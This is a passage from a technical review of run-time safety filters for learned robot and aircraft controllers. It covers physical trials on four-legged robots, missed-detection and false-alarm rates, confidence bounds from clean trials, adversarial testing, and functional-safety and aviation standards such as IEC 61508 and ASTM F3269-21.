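| Single learned controller | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
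| Obstacle-avoiding planner, learned gait | 5 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Planner that ignores obstacles, learned gait | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Obstacle-avoiding planner, model-based gait | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Planner that ignores obstacles, model-based gait | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Total in 50 runs | 31 | 1 | 48 | 9 |

The two planners that ignore obstacles inflate the collision totals for runs without a filter. When those planners are excluded, the filter still reduced collisions from 11 to 1 in 30 runs on the normal floor, and from 28 to 4 on the slippery one. Across all five controllers, the robot reached the goal in 87 of 100 runs with the filter and 21 of 100 without it.

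The study gives an intervention rate only for its simulations. With the single learned controller, the filter was active 59% of the time in successful runs. It raised the success rate from 75% to 91% but lowered the average speed from 2.1 to 1.2 m/s.

The researchers attribute the remaining collisions to disturbances beyond the estimated bound, errors in the network, and the delay before the bound reflects a new surface. Each estimate covers two seconds of movement, during which a robot walking at 1 m/s travels 2 metres.

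The filter was also too cautious for narrow corridors. To get the robot through them, the researchers ignored all laser readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of it. They also removed the 0.49-metre margin that normally allows for errors in the network. The robot got through, but with less protection than in the maze.

### A touchdown game against a person

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a learned filter against a human opponent. In each round, the attacker had to reach a line before time ran out, and the defender had to prevent this. The robot, a Unitree Go2, lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision.

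Wu and colleagues compared a controller trained and deployed with the filter against four that did not use it in training or in the physical game. The first of the four trained in runs that ended after a violation, and the second received a fixed penalty for each violation. The third used constrained policy optimisation, and the fourth used a penalty that adapted during training. Each controller played ten rounds in each role.

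| Controller | Attacking: scored | Attacking: stayed safe | Defending: held the line | Defending: stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and deployed with filter | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Runs ended after a violation | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Fixed penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Adaptive penalty | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The controller trained with constrained policy optimisation broke a safety rule in every attacking round. It stayed safe as a defender only because the robot crossed the field without ever challenging the attacker.

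The filtered robot did best, breaking a rule in 3 of its 20 rounds, compared with 6 of 20 for the strongest alternative. That difference could be due to chance. The person also played differently against each controller. When the filtered robot attacked, the person reached an average peak speed of 2.1 m/s, compared with 0.7 m/s against the adaptive-penalty controller. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the filtered robot faced the harder test.

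Wu and colleagues give no intervention rate for the physical games. Only one controller in those games was trained with a filter, and it was also the only one with a filter at run time, so the results can't separate the benefits of the two. In simulation, they added the filter to the other four controllers too. In the attack-and-defence game, the controller whose training runs had ended after a violation won 68.1% of its games without the filter and 46.0% with it. It stayed safe in about 69% of games either way. The controller trained with the filter won 77.5% of its games and stayed safe in 87.9%.

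The claim in the paper's text that adding the filter changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points holds only for a second simulated game, in which both robots try to score. In the game played against the person, adding the filter after training could lower win rates by much more.

### Avoiding a drone that changes direction

*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) measures safety by how much disturbance it would take to cause a failure, instead of by distance. Its value J(x) is the smallest total disturbance effort that could cause a failure from state x while the fallback policy is in control.

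For example, suppose a sudden push can increase the braking vehicle's speed, and the effort is the size of the increase. If the vehicle is 12 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, a push of 0.95 m/s can cause a collision, because a vehicle moving at 10.95 m/s needs 12 metres to stop. A stationary vehicle 2 metres from the wall would need a push of about 4.5 m/s to collide. The safety value V is 2 metres in both states, but the stationary vehicle can withstand a push almost five times as large.

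The simplest version of the filter switches to the fallback when J falls to a threshold D. The guarantee covers every disturbance whose total effort stays below D, including a short gust far stronger than a conventional disturbance bound would allow. The total effort of a weak wind that never stops would eventually exceed any D. But the proof counts only the effort between the last switch to the fallback and the failure, so this filter can withstand more than the theorem guarantees.

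In the physical test, a Unitree Go2 robot had to pass through four waypoints while avoiding a small drone that turned towards it at random moments. A simple waypoint controller issued the commands. In training, the drone had always flown straight at constant speed, so the turns acted as disturbances. For comparison, So and colleagues also tested two learned reachability filters, one that ignored disturbances and one with a fixed disturbance bound. Their own filter had the highest safety rate, followed by the one with the fixed bound. In one run with the filter that ignored disturbances, the drone turned into the robot's path and the two collided.

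So and colleagues show the safety rates only in a chart and don't state the number of trials or the intervention rate. They approximate J with neural networks and note that the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the approximation.

### Shields on physical machines

Physical trials of shields computed from a formal rule are hard to find. Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on simulated tasks and Atari games, and newer probabilistic shields have mostly run on grid worlds and other simulated benchmarks. In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer still describe shielding as a "widely studied theoretical approach" and know of only one available tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments. A formal model of a walking robot would have to include every relevant way the robot might slip.

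Some robotics papers use "shielding" for a different kind of device. For example, Agile But Safe, which *One Filter to Deploy Them All* tested in the same maze, has an agile walking policy, a recovery policy that serves as the "shielding policy", and a network that decides when to switch between them. It is a learned switching filter, with no finite model or temporal-logic rule.

In the maze, the robot collided in 1 of 10 runs on the normal floor, both with and without the recovery policy. On the slippery floor, it collided in 8 of 10 runs with the policy and 9 of 10 without it. In simulation, the policy was active 3% of the time and barely slowed the robot, but it raised the success rate only from 75% to 80%. These results don't show how well a shield computed from a formal model would work on the same robot.

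### Why the results cannot be ranked

The table lists the main physical trials with a filter in place.

| Study | Machine and filter | Source of commands | Trials | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tearle and colleagues | Model car, predictive | Person, learned network | Not stated | None reported |
| Fisac and colleagues | Drones, reachability | Controller learning in flight | Three experiments | Repeated ground strikes in the flight without the model check |
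| Singletary and colleagues | F-16, barrier | Pilot | 14 scenarios | 0 |
| *One Filter to Deploy Them All* | Four-legged robot, learned reachability | Five controllers | 100 runs | 10 |
| Wu and colleagues | Four-legged robot, learned barrier | Learned network | 20 rounds | 3 |
| So and colleagues | Four-legged robot, learned barrier | Waypoint controller | Not stated | Chart only |

Failure rates from different tests are hard to compare, even when they are similar. The robot collided in 18% of its filtered runs on the slippery floor, and the filtered robot in the touchdown game broke a rule in 15% of its rounds. Without the filter, the same controllers collided in 96% of the slippery runs, while the best alternative in the touchdown game broke a rule in only 30% of its rounds. The tests also counted different failures, and only the touchdown game had an opponent who could look for weaknesses.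 Other physical demonstrations, such as the jump across a gap and the humanoids that avoided boxes or climbed stairs, came without failure rates.

Comparing these figures with those for shields would be even more misleading. Preventing every violation in a grid world with an exact formal model, as Pranger and Könighofer's shields do, shows that the proof and the software work. It doesn't test whether the model fits a real machine, which is mainly what the trial on the oily floor tested. But shields have enforced rules about the order and timing of actions, while the physical trials mainly concerned collisions, falls and fixed limits.

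A fair comparison would test a shield and a control-theory filter on the same machine, with the same learned controller, failure set and disturbances. The three-variable model in *One Filter to Deploy Them All* might be a practical starting point, because its grid has only 600,000 points. But building a shield would also require identifying every grid cell that the robot could reach in one step from each cell, including by slipping.

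## Judging whether a filter can be relied on

Anyone deciding whether to accept a filter should check five things before looking at trial results: the list of failures, the safe set, what the filter does when it finds no acceptable command, its computing time, and the faults it could share with the learned controller. The order matters because each check depends on the earlier ones. For example, a correct proof that the vehicle never touches the wall is of little use if the list of failures omits a collision with the truck behind it.

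### A complete list of failures

Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* that engineers must identify the hazards and define the operating conditions by means other than the filter.

One systematic method is Systems Theoretic Process Analysis. For every command, analysts ask what would happen if the machine gave it in the wrong situation, failed to give it, gave it too early or too late, or held it for the wrong length of time. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to a proposed flight test. A neural network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted one, while a barrier filter prevented collisions and kept the aircraft inside a boundary.

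For the braking vehicle, full braking can itself cause a crash if a truck is following closely, so the analysis must include the filter's own interventions. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists conditions in which the F-16's Auto GCAS must not start a recovery, such as landing, aerial refuelling or flying too slowly for the manoeuvre.

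### A safe set that the actuators can hold

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, describes a common circular argument. Researchers assume that some function h is a control barrier function, apply the standard theorem and conclude that the robot is safe. Kim calls h only a candidate until somebody has checked, with the real actuator limits, that it meets the definition in every state of the set.

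For the vehicle, h = s - v²/10 passes this check, but it fails if a disturbance can weaken the braking by 1 m/s². The designer then needs the smaller set s ≥ v²/8.

An invalid barrier function can be hard to notice in operation. Kim simulated a robot with a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² among ten round obstacles, using a high-order barrier function and 100 runs per setting. The robot never collided when both decay constants were 2 or less. When both were 5 and the top speed was 3 m/s, it collided in 82% of runs, but the infeasibility rate was only 2%. A low infeasibility rate is therefore weak evidence that the safe set is valid.

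The reviewer also needs to know what kind of guarantee the designer is offering. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns against using the same unqualified "safe" label for a proof about a simplified model, a guarantee under bounded disturbances and a good record on hardware. It recommends that designers report the safe set, the stopping set, the available control authority, the maximum latency and the sensors the filter depends on.

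### No solution, or a late one

Even if an acceptable command always exists, rounding errors can stop the solver from finding it. The designer therefore has to specify what the filter does when the solver fails, and the reviewer should test that behavior by making the solver fail on purpose. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues recommends a separate backup controller for such failures.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller. Filters that simulate a learned fallback policy before accepting a command also rely on such checks. The reviewer must then examine the checks rather than a proof about the backup.

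A filter's longest computing time matters more than its average. Suppose a filter usually takes 20 milliseconds but misses its 100-millisecond deadline once in 1,000 steps. At ten steps a second, this happens every 100 seconds. If the vehicle keeps its old command for one extra step at 10 m/s, it travels another metre before it brakes. The reviewer should measure computing times on the onboard computer while the learned controller and all other software are running. *Physical AI* describes reserving memory bandwidth for the filter, or running it on a separate real-time controller, so that other programs don't slow it down.

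### Faults shared with the learned controller

Suppose the distance sensor reads 5 metres too high, and both the learned controller and the filter use its readings. When the vehicle is 5 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the sensor reads 10 metres, so the filter has only just begun to brake. The vehicle hits the wall at about 7 m/s. The filter's software may be separate from the network, but both fail because they rely on the same wrong reading.

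Checking that the measured gap shrinks at the right rate easily catches some sensor faults but misses others. At 10 m/s, the gap should shrink by 1 metre every 0.1 seconds, so a sudden jump of 5 metres reveals an error. A constant offset of 5 metres goes undetected because the measured gap still shrinks at the right rate. Only a second, independent distance measurement would reveal it.

A filter can also cause harm if it acts on a bad reading. If an F-16's inertial navigation system failed, Auto GCAS might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore monitors the equipment it relies on and doesn't start a recovery if any of it has failed. This prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection. For the proposed wingman flight, Hobbs and colleagues also planned a separate monitor that could switch off both the network and its filter, and a safety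 pilot on board.

### Fatal commands passed and harmless commands blocked

A filter can make two kinds of error. A missed detection passes a command after which failure is unavoidable, and a false alarm blocks a command that would have been harmless. Each needs its own rate:

missed-detection rate = fatal commands passed / all fatal commands proposed
false-alarm rate = harmless commands blocked / all harmless commands proposed

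To calculate them, the tester has to know which commands were fatal. For a system with few state variables, the tester can check each command against a computed maximal safe set. For larger systems, the tester can start simulations from the state after each command and try the best available fallback policies against strong disturbances. The command was probably harmless if at least one policy reliably prevents failure, and probably fatal if none does, although a better fallback might have worked.

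The intervention rate can't replace these two rates. Suppose three filters each check the same 1,000 commands, of which 10 are fatal.

| Filter | Fatal commands passed | Harmless commands blocked | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 10 | 39 of 990 | 4.9% |
| B | 10 of 10 | 49 of 990 | 4.9% |
| C (switched off) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 0% |

A filter's intervention rate alone doesn't show whether it can be relied on. Two filters can intervene equally often even if one stops every fatal command and the other stops none. A filter that does nothing has a rate of zero, but a low rate can also mean that the controller rarely proposed anything dangerous.

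The developers of Auto GCAS also measured how early an intervention came, using the time left until a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers concluded that a recovery that began with less than 1.5 seconds left would not disturb an alert pilot. By the same measure, at 10 m/s the vehicle's barrier filter starts braking 1 second before the last possible moment with α = 1, and 0.2 seconds before it with α = 5.

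Which error matters more depends on the machine. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues contrasts Auto GCAS with lift doors, which are dangerous if they close on a person but only a minor annoyance if they reopen for no reason. During Auto GCAS's development, however, one pilot suggested that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. A high false-alarm rate can therefore leave the machine with no filter.

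### What clean trials establish

If a filter fails in a share p of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 - p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with n clean trials at 95% confidence is the p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

After 10 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 26%. After 100 it is 3%, after 300 about 1%, and for larger numbers of trials n it is roughly 3/n. In the maze trials with the four-legged robot, four of the five controllers had no collisions in ten filtered runs on the normal floor. Each of those results alone is compatible with a collision in one of every four runs. Kim notes that robot demonstrations typically have 10 to 100 trials.

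Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Commercial aviation allows a catastrophic failure at most about once in a billion flight hours, and showing this at 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and, as with conformal prediction, that they resemble later use. If engineers change the filter after a failure, they have to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different filter.

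### Testing with a controller that pushes

Testers should count how often a filter was needed, because a run in which it wasn't needed doesn't show whether it works. Suppose a filter fails half the times it is needed. If the controller gets into danger in only 1 of 100 runs, the filter fails in 0.5% of runs, and the chance of 300 runs in a row without a failure is 22%. If the controller gets into danger in every run, the chance of even 10 runs in a row without a failure is 0.1%. Testers should also repeat the same trials without the filter to see what it prevented.

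Testing with a mild controller can also miss a fault completely. The barrier filter with α = 10 and updates every 0.1 seconds can allow full acceleration when the vehicle is 12 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, after which it can't stop in time. But if the learned controller only coasts towards the wall, the vehicle always stops, however many trials the tester runs. At 10 m/s, the fault appears only when the gap is between about 11 and 12 metres and the controller is accelerating.

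Random tests could easily miss this narrow range. A search program varies the starting state, the commands and the disturbances, and keeps the changes that bring the simulated machine closer to failure. In this example, it would look for the lowest h after one step and find it at full acceleration from 12 metres. The tester can also train a second learned controller that is rewarded only for getting past the filter. A search that finds no failure doesn't prove the filter is safe, and it covers only the errors that the simulator reproduces. The tester should therefore repeat the worst cases on the real machine.

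The choice of robot can also make a test too easy. In Kim's simulations, a robot that could change its velocity instantly never hit a stationary obstacle, even when the filter only checked that the next position was free. With the same kind of check, a robot with acceleration limited to 5 m/s² collided in 87% to 93% of runs. Moving obstacles are harder even for the first robot, because stopping doesn't prevent every collision. Among 20 moving obstacles, a learned controller collided in 19.4% of 500 runs without a barrier filter and in 10.8% with one.

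### What functional safety standards accept

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. The general standard is IEC 61508, and ISO 26262 applies its approach to road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example when a working sensor does not recognise an obstacle. All three standards require developers to show that they have reduced risk to an acceptable level.

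Hess and colleagues calculate the rate of severe harm as a product of four factors:

rate of hazardous behaviour
× probability that it leads to a critical event
× probability that nothing can bring the event under control
× probability that the uncontrolled event causes severe harm

Suppose a learned controller fails to brake once in 1,000 hours. One in ten of these failures creates a dangerous situation, half of these situations end in a collision, and one in five collisions causes severe injury. This gives one severe injury in 100,000 hours. A filter mainly reduces the share of dangerous situations that end in a collision. If it lowers that share from a half to 1 in 1,000, the result is one severe injury in 50 million hours. To support the 1 in 1,000 figure by trials alone, the developer would need about 3,000 dangerous situations without a collision.

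Hess and colleagues conclude that a filter can in theory reduce the third factor to zero. This requires a certified safe set, complete knowledge of the possible states, commands and disturbances, and accurate measurements. Real machines never fully meet these conditions, so in practice a filter can only lower the probability. Using a filter does follow the recommendation in newer AI documents, including ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800, to monitor learned components and intervene when they leave their limits.

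Hess and colleagues also expect filters to reduce testing, because one proof could cover a whole class of similar situations. They present this as an open question, since nobody has measured the reduction against the procedures that the standards prescribe. Such a proof shows that the machine stays in the safe set if the assumptions hold, but the developer still has to supply evidence for the list of hazards, the operating conditions, the disturbance bound, the sensors and the computer.

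### What aviation asks for

Aviation engineers use the term run-time assurance for a filter around a component they can't certify in the usual way. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) describes how to build one, mainly for unmanned aircraft. The uncertified component can be a neural network, a commercial product or a human pilot.

The standard places four parts around this component. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor detects problems, a recovery function provides a safe alternative, and a switch selects the output. Developers must build all four to the level of rigour required by a safety assessment of the aircraft.

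The developer must also determine the system's coverage, the conditions in which both the monitor and a recovery function work. If a vehicle's monitor works up to 15 m/s but engineers have shown that the brakes work only up to 10 m/s, coverage ends at 10 m/s and the vehicle can use the filter only up to that speed. The developer must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, including the time to select and start the recovery function, and make sure that the system detects and handles failures of its own parts.

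The standard recommends but does not require setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing chattering. It also advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls F3269-21 and its predecessor the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance, which it considers the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term. Rules for AI in aviation are still developing. In September 2026, the European regulator was moving towards requirements for specific domains, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

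### Whether a small filter is easier to certify

The filter for the braking vehicle checks one inequality, while a driving network may have millions of weights. Hobbs and colleagues argue in their tutorial that a filter is generally easier to verify because it doesn't have to perform the task well. Verifying the filter also doesn't get harder as the network grows, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they retrain the network. F3269-21 lists such updates after certification among its benefits.

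But the inequality contains the gap, the speed and the assumed braking, and someone must certify all three. If a second neural network estimates the gap from camera images, the safety argument again depends on a large network. If that network fails to detect a pedestrian, the filter will not brake for them. Hess and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis by assuming that the filter has exact information about both the machine's state and the harmful states. They also warn that proving a set of states safe can take as much effort as validating the original controller.

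How much a filter simplifies certification depends on how it gets its information. Auto GCAS uses navigation data and a stored terrain map and contains no neural network, so engineers could certify it without solving the problem of machine vision. For a car in traffic, a stored map can't show where pedestrians are. A separate radar could give the car's filter the distance to whatever is ahead without recognising it, but engineers would then have to show how often the radar misses a person.
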